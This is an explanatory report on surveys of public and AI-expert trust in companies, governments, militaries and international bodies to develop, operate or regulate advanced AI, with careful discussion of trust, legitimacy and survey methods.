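# Public and Expert Trust in Governments, Companies and International Bodies to Control Advanced AI

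## What it means to trust someone with advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including possible future ones that match or exceed human experts. A few technology companies have much of the ability to build them, and some policy researchers have proposed restricting control further by letting only licensed organisations run the most powerful models. A few organisations may therefore come to control such systems, which raises the questions of whom people want in charge and whether their opinion matters. Academics and polling firms have asked the public versions of the first question for years. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of 218 studies of attitudes to AI from 2014 to 2023, with about 1,800 questions on topics ranging from self-driving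 cars to regulation.

How much public opinion matters depends partly on what people do when they distrust those in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a survey paper from the US research institute RAND, cites earlier work in which trust in institutions affected public acceptance of new technologies and compliance with the rules on them. It argues that even a technically sound regime may meet resistance if the public wants oversight but distrusts the body that provides it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, makes a similar argument in its *Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*, saying that a trusted government can pass reforms and win cooperation while relying less on enforcement. In the related case of nuclear power, research reviewed by Dreksler and colleagues found that accidents such as Fukushima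 turned opinion against the technology, but that people's prior beliefs and trust influenced the effect.

Most of this evidence comes from fields other than AI, and attitudes do not reliably predict what people do. Dreksler and colleagues caution that someone who supports a use of AI may not intend to use it, and that someone who opposes it may never take political or other action against it. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to resist an AI regulator they distrust, but this has not been established. Dreksler and colleagues also give a reason for surveying people that does not depend on compliance: surveys are one way, though a limited one, for the people AI will affect to have a say in it.

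### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Survey researchers use "trust" and "confidence" more or less interchangeably to mean a respondent's stated expectation that an organisation will handle AI in the public interest. The OECD defines trust similarly but more generally, as a person's belief that another person or an institution will meet their expectation of positive behaviour. The economist Yann Algan reviews several rival definitions in *Trust and social capital* and argues for the same one as the OECD.

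According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who trusts someone accepts being vulnerable to them and relies on them to be competent and willing to do what the person wants. Many philosophers add that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. For example, someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Survey answers rarely show whether a respondent trusts an institution or merely relies on it. One respondent may express confidence in an AI company because she thinks its managers care about the public, and another because he thinks they fear lawsuits.

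An organisation is trustworthy if it deserves trust. Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. An organisation has perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right, and normative legitimacy if it actually does. Suppose the residents of an apartment block pay into a shared repair fund, and one of them, Ana, decides how to spend it. Her neighbours trust her, in that they expect her to spend the money carefully and on the building. She is trustworthy if she is in fact honest and competent, which her neighbours could misjudge in either direction. Most of them also believe she has the right to decide, because they remember electing her at a residents' meeting. This perceived legitimacy is why even the man who wanted a new lift instead of a new roof pays his share. But suppose nobody told the ground-floor tenants about the meeting. If a fair election must be open to everyone who pays, Ana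 lacks normative legitimacy, however many of her neighbours think she has the right to decide and however well she looks after the roof.

A pollster could measure how much Ana's neighbours trust her and whether they see her authority as legitimate. To learn whether she is trustworthy, someone would have to check the accounts. Whether she has the right to decide is partly a moral question, so polling her neighbours can't settle it.

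In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common, so other people's attitudes are poor evidence of whom or what it is sensible to trust. Financial professionals as well as ordinary savers entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents in Britain and Germany mistrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. Trustworthiness is also much harder to study than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill also objects that pollsters mostly ask about types of office holder or institution, whereas in practice people judge particular ones. Someone may have little trust in bank managers but a great deal in her own. Similarly, a low score for "technology companies" in a survey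 about AI is compatible with high trust in one of them.

Political theorists have long distinguished two senses of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that in the descriptive sense, which the sociologist Max Weber made influential, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. Weber thought that such belief produces steadier patterns of behaviour than self-interest or habit, which is another reason to expect opinion to affect compliance. In the normative sense, a regime is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification, and philosophers disagree about whether that standard should be consent, fair procedure or good results. An authority can be effective without being legitimate in this second sense if enough people go along with its false claim to the right to rule. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy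 of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* notes that the concept applies not only to states but also to international agencies and local councils. The same issue arises for a company when its decisions about AI bind people who never agreed to them.

Trust and perceived legitimacy often go together, but not always. A person may expect an AI company to behave well without accepting that it has the right to decide for everyone else. She may also accept that the decision belongs to her elected government, even if she expects it to handle AI badly. Answers to questions about trust are therefore only indirect evidence of perceived legitimacy.

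### Developing, operating and regulating

People generally trust others only with particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual form of trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. With advanced AI, X can include developing, operating or regulating a system. Developing means designing and training it. Operating means running it and deciding who may use it and for what. Regulating means setting and enforcing rules for others who develop or operate such systems.

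A nurse whose hospital is about to buy an AI system that reads scans may think the firm behind it has excellent engineers and trust it to build something reliable. She may also suspect that the firm would play down the system's errors if reporting them hurt sales, and so want someone else to check it. These views are consistent, because the first is about the firm's competence and the second is about its motives, but they leave her with no good way to answer a pollster who asks whether she trusts the firm "on AI".

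Past a certain point, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less that person can be said to trust them. A respondent who wants inspectors in every AI laboratory shows limited trust in the laboratories and perhaps a good deal of trust in the inspectors. However, support for regulation is not by itself evidence of trust in the government that would carry it out.

Sargent and colleagues pay special attention to "operator control", meaning who would have permission to run and deploy the most capable models. Under some proposals, a national government would license operators, such as public laboratories, private contractors and certain universities, without having to run any models itself. Proposals for international bodies also differ in whether the body would run models itself. One modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would keep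 a register of approved operators and send inspectors to the sites where they train models. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly, could operate its own advanced systems. A respondent who favours "an international body" might mean either.

A single survey question can also blur the roles of operating and regulating AI. In their own survey, Sargent and colleagues asked US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and included "no oversight necessary" among the answers. People who chose that answer were giving a view on regulation in reply to a question about operation.

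Trust in an AI system is separate from trust in any organisation. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day may distrust the company that runs it. *Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on public attitudes to AI, treats trust in a system's competence, in technology companies, in government regulators and in scientific experts as distinct attitudes that cannot substitute for one another. It cites work by Molina and Sundar (2024) in which distrust of other humans could, under some conditions, raise people's trust in AI.

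### A single leader

A single leader is a company, state or international body so far ahead in AI that it alone makes the main decisions about advanced AI. A company with the best model is not a single leader if it is only a few months ahead of its rivals and has to follow the laws of the countries where it sells.

The surveys are relevant to several candidates for a single leader in advanced AI: a technology company, the US government or military, the Chinese state, the European Union and a new international body. A company would most likely become the leader by developing and operating its own systems, while a government might take control of systems that companies had built. The European Union has so far been prominent as a regulator through its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and requires assessments of the high-risk ones. To be the single leader, it would also need to control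 the most advanced systems.

Survey answers do not always distinguish between these candidates. Sargent and colleagues offered "a foreign government" as one option, which they describe as covering both European regulation and Chinese models with close ties to the state. An American who would accept rules from Brussels but never control from Beijing could not express the difference. More broadly, people who trust an organisation while rivals, courts or voters can restrain it may not trust it without those restraints, so a question about today's companies and governments supports only cautious conclusions about a future single leader.

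### How to read the surveys

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of question. A rating question calls for a separate judgement of each organisation. O'Neill mentions a British example from 2007, an Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. The percentages need not add up to 100, and every profession on the list could have scored high, or low. A single-choice question makes the respondent pick one organisation from a list. Here the shares do add up to 100, apart from rounding and people who skip the question, and a small share need not mean distrust. Imagine a town where everyone rates universities at nine out of ten and the national government at eight. On a single-choice question the government would score zero. (Some researchers use a conjoint experiment instead, as in *Governing Artificial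 Intelligence* (2026): people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters.)

Survey results also depend on whether respondents can answer "don't know". Without that option, people often give an opinion on a subject they have never thought about. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used included it.

Even a well-designed poll reaches only a sample, and the margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move the result from the true figure. For a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, and a random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, it gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if researchers repeated the poll many times and calculated the range each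 time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is wider for subgroups, at about 6 points for 250 people, and for gaps between answers. If 30% of 1,000 respondents choose one organisation on a single-choice question and 26% choose another, the margin on the 4-point gap is about 4.6 points, so the first organisation may not be ahead.

The formula assumes random selection, which many AI surveys do not use. For a randomly recruited panel, the survey organisation draws people or addresses by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, and invites them to answer surveys over time. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. For a quota sample of volunteers, a firm accepts people who have signed up for online surveys until it has the right numbers by characteristics such as age, sex and region. Among 112 studies in the same database, 18% used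 random selection, 39% used quotas or statistical adjustments, and 43% recruited people online with neither. Quota samples are also common in large official surveys. The OECD relied on them in most of the countries in its 2025 survey.

Researchers can correct some imbalances by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Sargent and colleagues weighted their 2,000 respondents to match US census figures for combinations such as gender with age and gender with education. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people who volunteer for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, their answers about AI companies may be more favourable, and the weights would not correct for this. Careless or dishonest answers can also distort results. Dreksler and colleagues report that Pew Research Center,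 a US polling organisation, found that between 4% and 7% of respondents from volunteer online sources gave bogus answers with a consistently positive slant. On a question asking people to rate their trust in several organisations, such respondents would raise every organisation's score.

Surveys of many countries also report the median across countries. Suppose the shares who trust an organisation in five countries are 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%. The median is 40%, the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking. Each country counts equally, whatever its population, so the median is not the share of all people in the five countries who trust the organisation. It also does not show how much the countries differ, which in this example is from 20% to 80%. The middle country for one organisation may not be the middle country for another, so the difference between their medians may not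 match the gap in any actual country.

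## The US public in 2018 and machine learning researchers in 2019

In June 2018, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues put similar questions to people who publish research on machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Both groups judged a long list of organisations one by one, so their answers can be compared. The surveys are now dated. When YouGov did its interviews, OpenAI was still a non-profit and the release of ChatGPT was more than four years away.

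### Whom Americans trusted in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, first asked people how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". Each respondent rated five organisations picked at random from a list of 15. They then asked about confidence in organisations to manage "the development and use of AI", and respondents rated five from a partly different list. (Zhang and Dafoe say this list also had 15 organisations, but their questionnaire includes only 13, and the number of answers fits 13.) The possible answers were "a great deal of confidence", "a fair amount", "not too much", "no confidence" and "I don't know".

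Each person rated only a few organisations, so each organisation received between 597 and 827 ratings, and the margin of error for a single percentage is 3 to 4 points. But the respondents were volunteers, whom YouGov chose from its online panel to match a random sample of American adults on key demographics.

The table gives the share of respondents who had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each organisation, and the share who had none. A dash means the question did not cover that organisation. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a scientific society. The NSA is the US agency that intercepts communications.

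| Organisation | Confident it would develop AI well | No confidence | Confident it would manage AI well | No confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 13% | – | – |
| US military | 49% | 14% | – | – |
| Technology companies in general | 44% | 15% | 42% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 18% | 38% | 24% |
| International research body (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 17% | 37% | 20% |
| Amazon | 40% | 22% | 35% | 25% |
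| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | 14% | – | – |
| Google | 39% | 22% | 33% | 25% |
| NSA | 38% | 23% | – | – |
| Scientific association (e.g. AAAI) | – | – | 38% | 15% |
| Apple | 37% | 22% | 33% | 24% |
| FBI | 35% | 27% | – | – |
| CIA | 35% | 26% | – | – |
| NATO | 30% | 23% | – | – |
| US civilian government (develop) or federal government (manage) | 30% | 24% | 27% | 32% |
| United Nations | – | – | 29% | 32% |
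| International organisations (e.g. UN, EU) | – | – | 28% | 27% |
| US state governments | – | – | 27% | 30% |
| Facebook | 19% | 41% | 21% | 37% |

The second list also included the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Its average score equalled AAAI's.

University researchers and the military ranked highest, and the one-point difference between them is far too small to put either ahead. About half of the respondents still did not express a fair amount of confidence in them. Both appeared only on the list for developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) explain in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one of the two questions seemed inappropriate for some organisations. The survey therefore does not show whether Americans wanted either group to make rules for others.

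Respondents were more likely to trust technology companies than the federal government to manage AI, by about 15 percentage points, which is far more than chance would explain. (The text of the 2019 report gives 41% and 26%, but its detailed tables add up to 42% and 27%.) "Managing" AI could mean either operating or regulating it, and a respondent could trust Microsoft to operate AI but not to regulate it, so the gap doesn't show that Americans preferred self-regulation to regulation by the state. Although 82% of the same respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, many Americans may have had no view about who should provide it. In another 2018 survey, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of the respondents did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

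Confidence in companies differed only modestly between developing AI and managing it. It was 3 to 6 points lower for managing AI in the case of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and slightly higher in the case of Facebook. Naming a company sometimes made as large a difference. For managing AI, every named company scored below "technology companies" in general, the reverse of O'Neill's example of the bank managers.

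Respondents had much less confidence in Facebook than in the rest. YouGov interviewed them two months after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data without authorisation. The scandal can't fully explain the result, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a small pilot survey in July 2017.

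Some of the other low scores reflect unfamiliarity more than distrust. About 23% of respondents gave no opinion on a non-profit such as OpenAI and 21% gave none on NATO, even though they could read a short description by hovering over the name. Among people with an opinion, 52% were confident in the non-profit and 51% in technology companies, whereas in the full sample the companies were 5 points ahead. The United Nations' low score is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity, because only 13% of respondents said that they did not know and 32% had no confidence in it at all.

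None of this was about advanced AI in particular. Earlier in the survey, respondents had read a definition of AI and five examples from a list that included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. A respondent thinking of such examples could be confident that the military would develop AI well without having considered whether the military should control systems that match human experts.

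### Whether trust predicted support for developing AI

People who trust the scientists and regulators responsible for genetically modified food tend to accept it more readily, and studies of nanotechnology have found something similar. Zhang and Dafoe looked for the same pattern in AI and reported not finding it. They asked respondents how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and 41% supported it while 22% opposed it.

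They used linear regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others, such as age and education, constant. They sorted the organisations into companies, international bodies, parts of the US government, and a remaining group that included universities and non-profits, which they used as the baseline. The six coefficients for the other three types, across developing and managing AI, lie between −0.03 and 0.02. Each has a standard error of 0.02 or 0.03, so none is distinguishable from zero. Even effects at the ends of the margins of error would be small on a scale four points wide.

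It is unclear what these numbers measure, because the published tables give one coefficient for each type of organisation and none for trust itself. The coefficients may only record which types of organisation a person rated. The survey assigned these at random, so the coefficients would then be close to zero however much trust mattered. Or they may compare the effect of trusting, say, companies with the effect of trusting universities and non-profits. Values near zero would then mean that the effects are about the same size, and all of them could still be positive. Zhang and Dafoe also call the analysis exploratory because it was not in their preregistered plan. The finding is therefore weak evidence against a link between trust and support.

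The regression measured support for developing AI in general, so even if trust and support really were unrelated in 2018, distrust could still harm an organisation that wants to lead in AI. Someone may want AI that reads cancer scans and still object to Facebook building it. Respondents also judged only whether an organisation would act in the public interest. Support for AI might depend more on an organisation's competence, transparency or honesty, which Zhang and Dafoe suggest future surveys should also ask about.

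### How machine learning researchers answered in 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Most had a paper at one of the 2018 conferences, and others had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey. The researchers were offered a one in ten chance of a $250 gift card for responding. 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the survey, and 434 answered the questions on trust.

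The researchers who replied differed slightly from those who did not. About 80% worked in academia and a third were still doing a PhD, compared with 68% and a fifth in a sample of people who did not reply. More than half of those who replied worked in North America, but only 27% had earned their first degree there, while 39% had earned it in Asia and 29% in Europe. About 91% were men, close to the share among those who did not reply.

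The wording differed from the 2018 survey's. Researchers had to suppose that each organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and say how much they trusted it to do so in the best interests of the public. This is closer to asking about a single leader than any question the American public answered, although the wording did not specify that the organisation would decide alone. Each researcher again rated five organisations, from 0 ("no trust at all") through 1 ("not too much") and 2 ("a fair amount") to 3 ("a great deal").

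The next table compares the average scores, with the public's answers converted to the same scale. Most of the researchers' averages are based on 100 to 134 ratings, with a margin of error between 0.1 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues replaced "don't know" with the overall average, which pulls the scores of little-known organisations towards that average. Their chart also combines the public's scores for developing and managing AI, but the table lists them separately because the roles differ.

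| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | US public, to develop AI, 2018 | US public, to manage AI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific association (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research body (e.g. CERN) | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 (as an example of a non-profit) | – |
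| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | – | – |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | – | – |
| US military (researchers based in the US) | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Tencent | 0.69 | – | – |
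| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | – | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – | – |
| Chinese military (researchers based in the US) | 0.30 | – | – |

Only scientific associations and an intergovernmental research body scored above 2, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such organisations play little part in developing or managing AI. The intergovernmental body was a proposed AI laboratory "similar to CERN". Unlike Google and the US government, it had no past failures, such as delays, scandals or quarrels between member states, that people could hold against it.

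Among the researchers, OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Google all scored about halfway between "not too much" trust and "a fair amount". Amazon and Apple scored somewhat lower, and Facebook scored lowest of the American companies, as it had with the public. Between the surveys, in March 2019, OpenAI announced a move from being a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company, so the researchers were judging a different sort of organisation from the one Americans had read about in 2018.

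The low scores for Chinese organisations depended heavily on where researchers had studied. Zhang and colleagues estimate that researchers with a first degree from the US gave Western companies an average of 1.16 and the three Chinese companies (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) 0.46. Those with a first degree from China trusted both groups more and distinguished less between them, giving averages of 1.56 and 1.29. Ratings of the Chinese government differed even more, averaging 1.30 among researchers with a Chinese degree and 0.14 among those with an American one, though only 14 and 27 people in these groups rated it.

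These answers all predate the current generation of AI systems, and surveys of AI experts since 2024 are a better guide to current views in the field.

### Why the two groups disagreed about the military and international bodies

The American public gave the US military a trust score of 1.56 for developing AI, while machine learning researchers working in the US gave it 0.73. The difference of 0.83 has a margin of error of about 0.2. Researchers gave the UN 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06, a difference of 0.68 with a similar margin. The public did not rate the EU by itself. The closest item, "international organizations (e.g., United Nations, European Union)", scored 1.10, compared with the researchers' 1.98 for the EU, so this larger gap is not a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues intended "European Union" to include universities and other institutions within its borders as well as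 its government. If respondents understood it that way, part of the EU's score reflects trust in European universities.

One possible explanation is that the researchers came from all over the world, while the public sample was American. People from other countries have less reason to admire the US military, and perhaps more reason to like the UN. The results for subgroups count against this as the main explanation. The figure of 0.73 for the military already comes only from researchers based in the US, and the same group gave the UN 1.77 and the EU 1.91. Many of them had presumably moved there from abroad, so the country of their first degree is a better test:

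| Rated by | US military | United Nations | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2018 | 1.56 | 1.06 | – |
| All researchers | 0.68 | 1.74 | 1.98 |
| Researchers based in the US | 0.73 | 1.77 | 1.91 |
| First degree in the US | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| First degree in China | 0.56 | 1.85 | 2.06 |

Only researchers based in the US or China rated the US military. Researchers with American degrees rated the military a little higher and the EU a little lower, but their ratings of the military and the UN were still far from the public's. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, which are about 0.4 because only 17 people with American degrees rated the US military and 22 rated the UN. Researchers with a first degree in Asia gave the EU 2.15 and those with one in Europe gave it 1.96, so the EU's high score was not due to Europeans rating their own institutions.

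Researchers based in the US trusted the US government as a whole about as much as the American public did, but they disagreed with the public about the military. They gave the government 1.11, while the public gave it 1.16 for developing AI and 1.05 for managing it.

That suggests a second explanation, that researchers objected to weapons. Zhang and colleagues asked whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three military or intelligence uses of AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without further human input, 58% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. Opinion was divided on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. For software to organise military storage and transport, 44% were supportive and 14% opposed,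 so these researchers did not oppose all military work.

In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. Researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons were more likely to support the decision.

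Opposition to autonomous weapons may explain researchers' distrust of the military, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether the same people held both views. A comparison between subgroups offers an indirect check. Researchers in academia and industry were almost equally opposed to work on autonomous weapons, with averages of −1.31 and −1.29 on a scale from −2 to 2. If this opposition determined how far they trusted the military, the two groups should have rated it about equally. However, the US military's average trust rating was 0.54 among academics and 1.00 among industry researchers. This difference, based on 39 and 19 ratings respectively, is only just larger than chance would explain, so it is only weak evidence against the weapons explanation. Because the survey overrepresented academics, it may also have overstated the field's distrust of the military, though even the industry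 researchers' average was well below the public's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Americans trust the military with AI because they trust it in general. They cite a survey in which 83% had at least a fair amount of confidence that the military would act in the public interest. This fits the military's place near the top of the 2018 ranking. The figure for AI was 49%, so much of that confidence did not carry over, though 12% of respondents gave no opinion.

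The two groups also answered different questions. Researchers imagined organisations that could strongly shape advanced AI, whereas the public rated the military on developing AI and the UN on managing it. A difference in wording that raised or lowered every score would not explain why researchers trusted the military less and the UN more than the public did, and the two groups gave Google and Microsoft very similar scores. Still, an army with great influence over advanced AI may be more alarming to imagine than one developing AI, so the wording could have lowered researchers' score for the military in particular. Settling this would require asking both groups the same question, preferably with enough highly educated Americans from outside the field to separate the effect of working on AI from that of education.

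Both the public and the researchers trusted a research organisation like CERN more than the UN, the public by 37% to 29% for managing AI and the researchers by 2.08 to 1.74. The researchers trusted both organisations much more than the public did.

### The military in later surveys

*TechPulse 2024* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2024) reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,132 American adults, conducted online on 28 and 29 February 2024. The poll asked how much they trusted or distrusted ten kinds of organisation to "use AI responsibly". The military and healthcare organisations came first, at 55% each, followed by higher education at 52% and law enforcement at 49%. Only 35% trusted the civilian government, the same share as for US corporations, and 29% trusted social media companies. News stories sometimes cite the military figure, including one by the company Verbit, republished by Local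 News Matters, that correctly credits the poll.

Zhang and Dafoe asked about confidence in the military to develop AI, while Morning Consult asked about trust in it to use AI and offered different answer options. The six-point difference between their results therefore does not mean that trust in the military has risen by that much since 2018. In both surveys, the military was at or near the top, about 20 points ahead of the civilian government.

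Stevens Institute's earlier polls used the same question, so they allow a better comparison over time. Trust in the military was about 56% in September 2021, fell to 48% in April 2023 and had recovered by February 2024. *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2021) and Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) each had a sample of 2,200 adults, so a change of 7 or 8 points is too large to attribute to chance. Trust in healthcare organisations fell and recovered by nearly as much, which suggests the cause had little to do with the military itself.

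Americans therefore still rated the military among the most trusted users of AI in early 2024, but that poll is more than two years old, and opinion had shifted 8 points between one poll and the next. Trusting how the military uses AI is also different from wanting it to use more, and according to the Verbit story, only about a third of respondents in 2024 thought the military or the police should expand their use of AI.

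## AI experts surveyed since 2024

Two large surveys from 2024 asked AI experts about companies or governments, but neither reports how much those experts trust the United Nations, the European Union, the Chinese government or any particular company. The best evidence on those organisations is still the 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, which predates ChatGPT by three years. No published survey since 2019 appears to have asked AI researchers to rate a similarly long list of organisations.

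### The University College London survey

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from University College London (UCL). The UCL team collected 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a questionnaire to 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them, or about 4% of those invited.

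About 77% of these researchers worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. They came from 92 countries, with 25% working in the US, 29% in the EU, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English. The team chose whom to invite at random, but O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

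A majority of respondents agreed that "the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them, though the questionnaire didn't define the term. Only one in four thought that companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% chose the strictest option, that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of researchers in industry.

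These answers suggest that many researchers want limits on AI companies, but none of the answers directly measures trust. A researcher could expect Google to act in the public interest and still want universities to set more of the research agenda, or could trust the creators of AI and still want them held responsible. "The people who create AI systems" could also include many of the academics who were answering.

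The survey has even less on governments. Almost all the researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but this is what they want regulators to do, not what they expect them to do. Asked how governments should change their funding of AI, they strongly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This fits the low trust in militaries that researchers expressed in 2019, but a researcher could trust the military and still think it has enough money.

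The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, placing some in two or three. The table shows the four most common worries, the worries most relevant to who controls AI, and existential risk.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
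| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power in a few dominant actors | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development driven by profit | 3.2% |
| Irresponsible developers or users | 3.0% |
| Control and behaviour of big technology companies | 2.1% |
| Lack of public involvement in governing AI | 0.1% |

Concentration of power, the profit motive and big technology companies add up to 9.2%, or less if some answers fell into more than one of these categories. Worries about companies and concentrated power were therefore at most about as common as worries about misuse. But each researcher could name only one main worry, so neither these low figures nor the 3.4% for existential risk measure how many researchers took those risks seriously.

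The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". This roughly means having a say in how people use AI but less of one in what researchers set out to build. The report also found that researchers tend towards a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's doubts about a technology to a lack of understanding. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks. Researchers in companies were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much.

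These attitudes may help explain why researchers in 2019 ranked scientific associations and a CERN-like laboratory highest, since experts would run both. They are also a reason not to assume that researchers speak for everyone else. According to the 2025 report, researchers and the public share many concerns about what could go wrong, but they gave different answers on who should make sure that people use AI safely.

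### Confidence in American companies and the US government

Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the American public the same two questions about confidence (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It surveyed 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 12 and 18 August 2024. To find experts, it listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024 and removed those who lived outside the US. The conferences included NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit, and meetings on ethics and government, so an "AI expert" could be someone who builds AI systems, sells them or studies their effects on society.

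Pew's list of experts had 8,377 names. The first invitations produced very few replies, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin and offered a $25 gift card. By 31 October, 1,013 experts had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. About two thirds worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company and 2% in government. Students made up 40% of respondents. Nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so Pew did not weight the answers and says the results represent only the experts who responded.

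One question was about confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and the other was about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly".

| Amount of confidence | Public, in the government | Experts, in the government | Public, in companies | Experts, in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7% | 13% | 8% | 16% |
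| Some | 22% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Not too much | 41% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| None | 21% | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| Not sure or no answer | 10% | 4% | 9% | 2% |

More than half of the experts and more than half of the public had little or no confidence in either the government or companies. The experts were slightly less negative than the public about companies (55% versus 59%) and clearly less negative about the government (53% versus 62%).

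Many experts evidently expect AI to turn out well without having much confidence in the companies building it. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were 39 points apart on this question and 4 points apart on confidence in companies.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of 2018, when 44% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest. Pew's scale had five levels of confidence instead of four, with "some" in the middle, and many people who would have chosen "a fair amount" on the earlier scale may have chosen "some" on Pew's. Pew also asked about all US companies, not only those in technology. Confidence may well have fallen between 2018 and 2024, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

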